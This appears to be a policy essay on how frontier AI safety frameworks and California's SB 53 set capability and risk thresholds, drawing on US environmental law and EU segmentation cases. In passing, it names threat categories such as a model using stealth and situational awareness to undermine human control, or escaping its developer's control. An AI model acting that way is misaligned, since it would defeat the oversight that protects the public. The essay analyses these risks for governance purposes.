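| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential; or, at a second level, replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | No threshold in this policy | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress |
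| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Remove bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute novel attacks from a general goal | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
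| Google, critical capability levels | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on the same scale | Substantially accelerate AI progress from historical rates, or fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

The three biological thresholds specify who receives the help more clearly than how much help is too much. Anthropic gives a science undergraduate as an example of someone with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's "novice" is similar. OpenAI also specifies a baseline for comparison, which is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. An evaluator could therefore give one group of novices the model and another group only the older tools, and compare how many complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous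 one. Suppose 10 percent succeed with the older tools and 20 percent with the model. The success rate has doubled, but 80 percent of the people with the model still failed. The word "meaningful" doesn't settle whether such a model crosses the threshold, and evaluators who choose a number after seeing the results may choose a convenient one.

Anthropic's second biological threshold is more precise because footnotes define its vaguest words. To meet it, a model must let a "well-resourced team" do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. A small number means, for instance, hundreds, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The resulting weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Evaluators can't test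 this directly without making the weapon, so they must infer the answer from safer parts of the work.

OpenAI defines severity more explicitly than Google does. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the terms of the 1978 NEPA rule, these numbers measure intensity, while the novice with 2021 tools is part of the context. Google adds a lower biological level for a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe", so its evaluators must be able to distinguish significant harm from severe harm.

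The cyber thresholds are harder to apply. The key word in OpenAI's High level is *automating*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the level as vague because AI could make human attackers much more effective before it automated anything. The level's wording on removing a bottleneck could cover that case, but only on a generous reading. The Critical level leaves several quantities undefined, such as "many" systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met this level. Its *Path to Astra* described a model that can find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is arguably easier to satisfy than the original "without human intervention", since a person could still guide some steps.

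Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but a separate framework that the company publishes to comply with SB 53 covers cyberattacks and sorts capabilities into tiers. A reader who compares only the main policies would wrongly conclude that Anthropic doesn't assess cyber capabilities.

Small differences in wording also matter in the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's automation test allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces, while Google's requires roughly equal costs. If a research staff cost $1 billion a year, a system that did all its work for $4 billion would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. Google's phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, which might have an easily automated job, or every team, including those with the hardest jobs. The second reading is more natural, but writing "every team" would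 remove the doubt.

These texts may soon be out of date. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change its framework, though Anthropic still listed its July version as current on December 2, 2026.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic's other AI research test, the most quantitative, applies when the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and automated research is a plausible and substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

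In a footnote, Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. It gives the example of a baseline year in which a developer uses 3 times as much computation and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these produce an "effective scale-up" of 3 × 3 = 9, meaning that the developer gets the results it would have got from 9 times as much computation with the old algorithms. A second year at the same pace multiplies the total by 9 again:

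9 × 9 = 81

A developer would therefore need about an 81-fold scale-up in one year to meet the test. Progress of this kind multiplies, so twice the baseline rate of 9-fold a year is 9 × 9. An 18-fold scale-up in a year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. In general, if the baseline is a B-fold scale-up each year, k times that rate is a B^k-fold scale-up each year.

If computation in the example still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so researchers, human or AI, would have to improve algorithms three times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

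OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. On the same illustrative baseline of 9-fold annual growth in effective computation, that would mean growth of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, a year. OpenAI doesn't measure progress in effective computation, so the conversion is rough, but its acceleration test is clearly much harder to meet than Anthropic's.

The weak point of Anthropic's test is its unit of measurement. The 81-fold example uses effective computation, but the test concerns "aggregate capabilities", which have several possible measures. Judging by OpenAI's 2026 results, a company would have found a dramatic acceleration if it used pretraining loss, but might have found none if it used the capability index. A better-worded test would name the measure before the results came in. It would also set the baseline rate as a number, because "the rate we'd expect"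 is a judgment that the company can revise.

The phrase "observe or expect" also matters, because it lets the company cross the threshold on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before stated that its newest released model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one statement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The phrase is useful because a forecast can trigger precautions before the acceleration arrives, but a drafter who uses it should specify whether the test applies to a model or to the company.

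### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for "risk analysis and evaluation", the part that includes thresholds, was 17 percent.

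Stelling and colleagues scored companies on how well they defined the risk they were willing to tolerate, and none reached 25 percent. They wanted each company to state a maximum probability and severity of harm, then derive pairs of measurable thresholds from it. If a measure of the danger reached one threshold, a measure of the safeguards would have to reach the other. They often found words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't tell whether a company set its capability threshold at the right level.

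Companies could improve their frameworks somewhat by borrowing from each other. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest figure for any of the four parts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this part may still be in development, whereas companies can copy governance practices from older industries.

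The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Scoring also required judgment, and a young field was likely to do badly against standards from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions, so their scores apply to older ones. OpenAI's current framework predates the study. The low marks for risk tolerance are still convincing, because the current thresholds use the same vague words.

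### Choosing the level from the cost of errors

A threshold sets both the ability that counts as dangerous and how sure an evaluator must be that a model has it. Company frameworks usually express the required certainty in ordinary verbs. OpenAI's Critical cyber level applies to a model that "can" find and exploit flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not "rule out" that ability, which is a much lower standard of proof (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Google uses the lower standard in one of its levels, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model's stealth and awareness of its situation would let it significantly undermine human control.

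Decision theory offers a way to choose that standard. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the developer treats the model as dangerous, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If it treats the model as safe, the expected cost is p × M. Treating it as dangerous is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to

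p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a miss does 990. The cutoff is then a 10 / (10 + 990), or 1 percent, probability that the model is dangerous. A developer that was 98 percent sure its model was safe should still treat it as dangerous, because the remaining 2 percent is above the cutoff.

Only the ratio between the losses from a false alarm and from a miss matters, and the loss from a false alarm depends on what the threshold triggers. The figures below are invented and assume the same loss from a miss throughout.

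| What the threshold triggers | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 1 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Added safeguards | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Withholding the model | 110 | 990 | 10% |

The arithmetic supports demanding stronger evidence for restraint than for inquiry.

The rule rests on three assumptions: a model is either dangerous or safe, a correct decision causes no loss, and safeguards prevent all the harm. In reality, danger comes in degrees. If safeguards cause a loss of 10 whether or not the model is dangerous, the cutoff becomes F / M, which is still about 1 percent here. If safeguards prevented only half the harm, the avoidable loss from a miss would be 495 and the cutoff would rise to about 2 percent. The cutoff rises because weaker safeguards are less worth using, which is a reason to build better ones.

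Two further assumptions are harder to satisfy, namely that the developer can express lost sales, delayed medical research and mass deaths in one unit, and that it knows p. Evaluators can seldom tell a 1 percent probability from a 3 percent one, and the developer has an interest in low figures for both p and M. The formula can't settle such disputes, but people who use it have to state their disagreement. For example, someone who wants a cutoff of 20 percent has to accept that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, which seems implausible when a miss could lead to a pandemic.

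### Leaving time to prepare

Safeguards take time to build. If a developer starts only when a model crosses the threshold, it must either stop and wait or carry on without them. It therefore needs a warning level below the threshold. The gap depends on how fast capability is growing and how long the preparations take:

warning level = threshold / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If safeguards take six months to build, that length will grow about 3.2-fold in the meantime (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). The warning level must therefore be the threshold divided by about 3.2. If the threshold were tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, the developer would have to start building safeguards when its models could complete 10-hour tasks.

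This calculation assumes that growth stays steady and that the developer notices at once when a model reaches the warning level. If the developer tests every two months, a model could pass the warning level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The developer would then need eight months' notice, which requires a gap of about 4.7 times between the two levels. Security projects that took a year would require a gap of about 10 times. Progress also comes in jumps when a developer trains a new model, and a large jump could carry capabilities past both levels between tests.

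The measure must also be something that can meaningfully double, which is true of the length of a task but not of a 60 percent score on a virology exam. A trend in software tasks also doesn't show how quickly models are learning to help with laboratory work. For biology, a developer would need a separate trend or a different kind of warning sign, such as success at an easier step in the same process.

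Google's framework includes part of this idea in its "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress outpaces its "safety buffer", but the framework does not specify the size of that buffer. OpenAI's High level for AI research also works as a warning, since OpenAI expects to have made significant progress by that point on the security and safety research that the Critical level will require.

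Anthropic writes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research "may be sensible". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that a developer can easily miss such a warning. METR judged that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that recognizes a warning four months late has lost more than half of the 3.2-fold margin.

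## Allowing for rare but catastrophic outcomes

The worst harms that thresholds are meant to cover, such as a fire in a pool of spent nuclear fuel or an engineered pandemic, are unlikely in any given year, but either of these could do more damage than many likelier harms combined. Someone deciding whether such a risk is "significant" can consider its probability, its severity or both. This has been a difficult question in American environmental law since the 1970s, and the best answer there is that an agency must consider both probability and severity unless the probability is practically zero.

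### From worst cases to credible science

In 1978, the US Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued a rule for agencies that lacked information about a project's possible harm. The Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal, reprints the rule alongside the one that replaced it. An agency preparing an environmental impact statement had to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. Without that information, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the harm. If it went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. CEQ's guidance gave the example of a cooling-water plant that would suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery, along with less severe and more likely outcomes.

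CEQ came to believe that the rule led to "endless hypothesis and speculation". In 1983 it proposed applying the rule only to harms above some minimum probability, but withdrew the proposal after critics objected that it would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. In 1986 CEQ replaced the rule with one that set a standard for the evidence rather than a minimum probability. An agency that couldn't get the information had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the harm by generally accepted methods. It had to cover catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, was not pure conjecture and stayed within the "rule of reason". That doctrine excuses agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

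Under this rule, a very unlikely accident deserved study if its cause was well understood, but a frightening scenario with no scientific support did not. Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, nevertheless describes the new rule as a probability threshold. In its replies to public comments, CEQ instead described missing information as the trigger and scientific credibility as a standard for the analysis that follows. CEQ also required agencies to report responsible minority views, so they could not rely only on scientists who agreed with them.

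The rule applied only to an environmental impact statement (EIS), which an agency prepared only after deciding that a project's effects were significant. This left a large gap, because the rule did not settle whether an unlikely catastrophe was itself a reason to prepare an EIS.

The Supreme Court upheld the 1986 replacement rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department feared that the valley could lose more than half of its mule deer, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of 15 percent. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had ordered a worst-case analysis because it believed the 1978 rule only restated what judges already required. The justices unanimously disagreed, since earlier cases had required agencies to describe harm despite uncertainty, but not necessarily through a worst-case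 analysis. They noted that the 1986 rule kept the duty to describe remote but potentially severe effects. They added that NEPA would have let the Forest Service approve the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

About five weeks before the decision, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, more than the cleanup effort could handle. The law review article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* calls the timing ironic. But a large tanker spill was more than conjecture in 1989, so an agency following the 1986 rule should also have considered one.

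### Two nuclear cases

Two later cases concerned the earlier decision of whether a rare disaster can be significant enough to require an EIS. In the first, Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses such facilities, wrote a 26-page environmental assessment, found no significant impact and refused to consider the effects of a terrorist attack. A local group sued, and in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for the refusal.

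The NRC argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of issuing a license. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the "top to bottom" security review that the NRC was conducting against the same threat. The NRC also argued that nobody could quantify the probability of an attack. The judges replied that the agency could still study likely methods of attack, weak points and releases of radiation, as it already did elsewhere. The NRC called the group's request a demand for worst-case analysis, but the group wanted a study of the range of likely effects if an attack occurred, not just the most extreme one. Finally, the NRC said that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. The judges agreed that secrecy might justify changing the procedure, but said it did not excuse the NRC from doing the study.

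The same reasoning would make it hard for an AI company to call biological misuse speculative while paying a team to prevent it. Still, the group won only more analysis. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011). By then the Third Circuit had disagreed with the 2006 ruling. It decided in March 2009 that the NRC need not consider an airstrike on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009).

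In the second case, the NRC had to decide how safely power plants could keep spent fuel while the country had nowhere to bury it. In 2010 it found that a permanent repository would be ready "when necessary", and that plants could safely store the fuel for at least 60 years after their licenses expired. Several states sued, and in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) the D.C. Circuit threw out both findings. The NRC had "reasonable assurance" that somebody would build a repository, but it had not studied what would happen if nobody did. It had inferred that future leaks would be harmless because past ones had been, without ruling out that the plants had been lucky. For fires in the storage pools, it had estimated the probability but not the consequences.

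The judges held that an agency may skip the consequences only if a harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. They also rejected the states' argument that any higher probability requires an EIS. Once the agency has considered both, it may find that the expected harm is insignificant:

expected harm = probability × consequence

An agency that has not estimated the consequences of an outcome can't know whether the product of probability and consequences is small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later prepared an environmental impact statement on the continued storage of spent nuclear fuel, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the agency's work.

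### What survives after 2025

CEQ removed its NEPA regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, according to its rulemaking page. The removed regulations included the duty to consider unlikely catastrophes, which FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* (2025) reproduces in almost the same words as the 1986 version. Agencies remained bound by their own NEPA regulations, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, so the duty may survive wherever an agency had copied it.

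The court decisions are more durable, though not secure. *Methow Valley* still establishes that NEPA itself does not require worst-case analysis. The requirement in *New York* to consider both probability and consequence rests mainly on the statute and earlier cases, so removing CEQ's regulations doesn't overturn it. But in the 2025 Utah railway case, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, which makes a similar challenge harder to win.

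In July 2026, the NRC also proposed narrowing the duty to exclude effects that are remote in time or place or that follow from a long causal chain, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). State attorneys general (2026) from New York, California and a dozen other states urged the NRC to withdraw the proposal. Under such a rule, an agency could dismiss a disaster because of how it would come about, before considering how bad it would be. That would be a poor model for AI, because misuse usually leads to harm through a long chain of events after a model's release.

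### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53 sets a number for severity but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

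The severity level is much lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped cause a hundred incidents that each killed 40 people, none would qualify, despite the 4,000 deaths. The words "foreseeable" and "material" have to serve as the probability threshold, and two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material.

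### Setting capability thresholds from risk

An explicit risk threshold would settle that disagreement in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies state what probability and severity of harm they will accept. Other industries already do this. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

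Risk thresholds measure harm more directly than capability thresholds do, and they use the same units for a cyberattack as for a pandemic, so a company can spend its safety budget consistently across risks. A company that commits to a number beforehand also can't decide after seeing an estimate that the risk is acceptable, although it can still lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider the poor quality of risk estimates the main objection to risk thresholds. They therefore recommend using them mainly to help set capability thresholds, which evaluators can test more reliably.

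The link between the two is a risk model, which traces the path from a capability to a harm. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model enables a biological attack. It believes that two groups a year will try to make a weapon, and that 1 percent of those who master a crucial laboratory step will complete the rest. If the model raises the chance of mastering that step by u, it adds this many expected attacks a year:

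2 × u × 0.01

This reaches 0.001 when u is 0.05, so the capability threshold would be an improvement of 5 percentage points on the laboratory task. A model that raised novices' success rate from 10 to 20 percent would cross it, and the company would no longer have to argue about whether the help was "meaningful".

All these numbers are invented, and a real company would have only rough estimates of them. If 20 groups tried instead of two, the threshold would fall to half a percentage point, which is too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect. Because such estimates are uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They think regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate people to set the acceptable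 level of risk.

Regulators in other fields have not agreed on an acceptable probability for catastrophic accidents. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, British regulators accept a yearly probability of 1 in a million for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. For accidents that kill the same number at fixed installations and in tunnels, Swiss regulators accept only 1 in 100 billion.

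It also matters whether a threshold applies to each risk separately or to all of them combined. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A company with ten separate AI risks, each just below a 1 in 10,000 threshold, would have a combined risk of nearly 1 in 1,000.

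### When the probability is wrong

Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another has a 1 in 2 chance each year of killing 20. The first causes 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the second, which causes 20 / 2 = 10. Under SB 53, only the first could count as a catastrophic risk, because 20 deaths are too few however likely they are.

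Now suppose that the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the 20-death risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 times as bad |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 times as bad |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | One-tenth as bad |

The ranking reverses at 1 in 100,000. Experience is little help in choosing between the rows, because even if the true probability were 1 in 100 a year, there would be a 60 percent chance of 50 years without a disaster, and frontier AI has existed for only a few years. The harmless leaks in *New York* were weak evidence for the same reason.

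Averaging the estimates creates another problem, because the most alarming one largely determines the result. If the three probabilities in the table seem equally plausible, the average is about 3,400 expected deaths a year, and 99 percent of that comes from the highest probability. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger can extort money with an absurd threat by making the threatened harm large enough. CEQ's demand for credible scientific evidence is a practical defense because it excludes unsupported threats, but it could also exclude real dangers from a new technology that scientists have not had time to study.

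A more basic objection is that expected deaths leave out things people reasonably care about. The formula treats a million deaths in one year the same as 100 deaths a year for 10,000 years, though the first could destroy the institutions a society needs to recover and the second probably would not. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill groups of people. The formula also ignores who bears the risk. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, which is hard to justify by counting deaths alone.

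These are good reasons not to base the decision on one number, but they don't justify ignoring either the probability or the severity, as the NRC did with pool fires. A developer can calculate the expected harm across the range of plausible probabilities and see whether the decision changes. If it would tolerate at most half an expected death a year, all three rows exceed the limit, so the hundredfold error makes no difference. If it would tolerate 50, the lowest estimate is within the limit and the other two exceed it. The developer then needs better evidence about the probability. Until it has some, how cautious it is should depend on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss.

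## Defining the unit assessed and preventing splitting

In 1996 Ireland required an environmental assessment for any new forest larger than 70 hectares, counting adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, exposed a gap in that rule in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). A company that planted 207 hectares of bog needed an assessment, but three companies that planted 69 hectares each, side by side, did not, even though they would destroy the same area of bog.

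Every threshold applies to a unit, such as a forest, a pipeline or a model, and whoever defines the unit strongly influences whether anything crosses the threshold. Segmentation means dividing one project into parts that each fall below the threshold, which leaves the total effect unchanged. A developer can also shrink the whole project to just under the threshold, which reduces the harm a little. AI companies can do both. They train models in stages, derive smaller models from larger ones and release frequent upgrades, so they have many places to draw the boundary between one unit and the next.

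### When two projects are really one

In the early 1980s the US Forest Service planned a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area, a roadless part of a national forest in Idaho, so that it could sell the timber there. It wrote an environmental assessment (EA) for the road alone, and then one for each of three timber sales. Every EA ended in a finding of no significant impact, so the agency never prepared an environmental impact statement (EIS).

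In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit ordered one environmental impact statement (EIS) covering both the road and the timber sales. A case summary by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, quotes the main reason: the sales could not proceed without the road, and the road would not have been built without the planned sales. The lower court had feared that a combined study "would require needless speculation". But the Forest Service issued its first environmental assessment (EA) for a sale only nine months after approving the road, so a combined study would have required little speculation.

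A project may also be the first part of a larger plan and still make sense by itself. Los Angeles wanted an 18.6-mile subway, but federal budget cuts in 1984 left money for only the first four miles. Opponents argued that the government could not review those four miles separately. The D.C. Circuit's *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987) lists four things that courts consider when deciding whether a segment can have its own review:

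- whether it has logical end points
- whether it has substantial independent utility, meaning that it is useful without the rest
- whether it leaves alternatives open for later segments
- whether it avoids irretrievably committing federal money to related projects

The four-mile segment passed because it would connect the main railway station with several bus and rail lines and cut travel time across downtown by a quarter, even if nobody ever extended it. It also left the later route open. Planners had to find a new route beyond the first segment after a methane explosion in 1985, when Congress barred federal money for the subway unless the city agreed not to tunnel through the danger zone. The case was easier than the one in Idaho because the transit agencies had already completed an EIS for the full 18.6 miles in 1983.

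The pipeline in the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) was harder to divide into independent projects. Between 2010 and 2013, Tennessee Gas upgraded almost 200 miles of pipeline in four projects. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate pipelines, reviewed each one separately. In its environmental assessment of the third, the 40-mile Northeast Project, FERC ignored the other three and found no significant impact. By the opponents' count, that project cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four together permanently deforested 628.

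FERC argued that customers had signed separate contracts for each project's added capacity. The judges replied that all the gas passed through all the new sections, so nobody was a customer of the Northeast Project alone. FERC also argued that no end point was more logical than another. The judges said that reasoning would have let FERC approve the pipeline one foot at a time.

The projects also depended on one another financially. The first upgrade added about 130 miles of pipe and 350,000 dekatherms a day of capacity (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas). The Northeast Project added 636,000 with only 40 miles of pipe, nearly six times as much per mile. It could do this because it built on the first upgrade, so its usefulness was not independent of that upgrade.

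Timing also counted against FERC, since the other three projects were under construction or awaiting its approval while it reviewed the Northeast Project. JD Supra's *Timing is almost everything* reports that a later decision called this overlap the "critical" factor. If Tennessee Gas had finished the first upgrade a decade earlier, the judges would have been more willing to treat it and the Northeast Project as separate. A developer could exploit that by spacing its projects out, but building quickly may work just as well, because Tennessee Gas had finished all four upgrades before the court ruled.

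None of these tests depends on bad intent. Tennessee Gas said that it had not planned a series of upgrades when it began the first, and the judges accepted that this might be true. Bad intent doesn't always block a project either. Environmental Law Reporter's *Macht v. Skinner* (1989) describes a ruling that let Maryland split a light-rail line into parts that had no federal funding and so fell outside NEPA, even though the state was clearly trying to avoid the statute. A test that ignores motive suits AI, because engineers have ordinary commercial reasons to fine-tune or distill a model, and a regulator would struggle to prove any other motive.

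The American doctrine is weaker than it was in 2014. The *Delaware Riverkeeper* ruling relied on a definition of "connected actions" in the NEPA regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on where one project ends. However, WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County Advances Permitting Reform* warns developers that segmentation lawsuits remain possible.

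### Phases that nobody has approved yet

California's courts look further ahead. In 1985 the University of California bought a 354,000-square-foot building in San Francisco's Laurel Heights neighborhood and decided to move pharmacy laboratories there. Its environmental impact report covered only the 100,000 square feet then available. Tenants, mainly the state transportation department, occupied the rest under a lease that could end as early as 1990. The university argued that it did not have to study how it would use the remaining space because it had not formally approved any use.

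The Supreme Court of California's *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988) rejected the argument that a report need cover only what an agency has already approved. Such a report would merely justify decisions after the fact. The court held that under CEQA, a report must cover a future expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the project and will probably change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. The university's own report had estimated that the number of people in the building would rise from 460 to 860, which made the expansion hard to call speculative.

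The judges also recognized the danger of assessing a project too early, when there is little to study. They contrasted the university's building with two exploratory oil wells, which might or might not have led to commercial production. An agency can leave such an uncertain later phase out of its first assessment, but must study it before approving it. This rule is sensible for AI too. A developer that plans to give a chatbot control of a laboratory next year should assess that use now, but it can wait to assess an application that nobody has thought of.

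### Small plots in Ireland

The Irish case concerned the rules themselves rather than a particular project. Ireland was losing its bogs and limestone landscapes piece by piece to projects that each fell below the thresholds. A survey of the Burren, a limestone region known for its rare plants, found 59 newly cleared sites totaling 256 hectares. The sites averaged just over four hectares, while the threshold for land reclamation was 100 hectares. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the 50-hectare threshold. By the time anyone asked whether it needed an assessment, in 1996, the works had grown past 50 hectares.

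Ireland objected that the European Commission had not proved any abuse of the thresholds, and pointed out that the cleared sites covered less than 1 percent of the Burren. The CJEU replied that the Commission did not have to prove abuse, because the wording of the thresholds was itself defective. A state that sets a threshold by size must make sure that developers can't escape it by splitting projects. Otherwise every project of a given type might avoid assessment, even when the projects together are likely to have significant effects.

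This reasoning is useful to someone drafting an AI law because it lets a critic challenge a loophole before a company has used it. The court suggested several size thresholds that would vary with the nature and location of the project, and it did not require Ireland to assess every plot.

After the judgment, Ireland lowered its thresholds for mandatory assessment of peat and forestry projects, according to a legal database run by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. But in June 2026 the European Commission took Ireland back to court. In *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, the Commission acknowledges that Ireland had acted against the state peat company and some large private operators, but says that significant cutting continues without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and that local authorities are not enforcing the law. Small sites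 are numerous and hard to monitor, so a rule that covers them needs inspectors as well as a good definition.

### Projects just below the threshold

British solar farms are a well-known example of projects apparently sized to stay below a threshold. Until recently, a farm with a capacity above 50 megawatts needed national consent, which is slower and more expensive than permission from the local planning authority. Many developers proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts. The government has since raised the threshold to 100 megawatts. Frankham's *6 months on Opportunities and risks for medium utility scale solar developers* (2026), a consultancy's review of the change, describes a "notable absence" of projects between 51 and 100 megawatts under the old rule.

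The gap is good evidence that the threshold influenced design, but it doesn't show how many developers shrank their farms. Some may instead have gone above 100 megawatts to spread the cost of a national application over more panels. Distinguishing the two responses would require counting projects of each size before and after the threshold changed. If developers had been shrinking their farms, there would be a cluster just below 50 megawatts that thinned out after the change.

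A similar cluster could form just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that had used 9.9 × 10^25 operations could stop training or put its remaining budget into a different model. Outsiders can look up a solar farm's capacity in its planning application, but would have trouble detecting a cluster of models without the developers' compute figures.

Lowering the threshold covers the existing cluster just below it, but a new cluster may form below the new threshold. Increasing the duties gradually is a better remedy, because crossing the threshold then adds less of a burden. Letting a regulator order tests below the threshold would also help.

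### What counts as one model

Under the independent-utility test, which works well for the stages of training, those stages belong in one unit. After pretraining, a model can continue a piece of text, but it is a poor assistant until the developer trains it further. A company that spends heavily on pretraining usually does so because it plans those later stages, just as the Forest Service built its road because it planned to sell timber.

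SB 53 counts every stage of training toward its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model qualifies as a frontier model.

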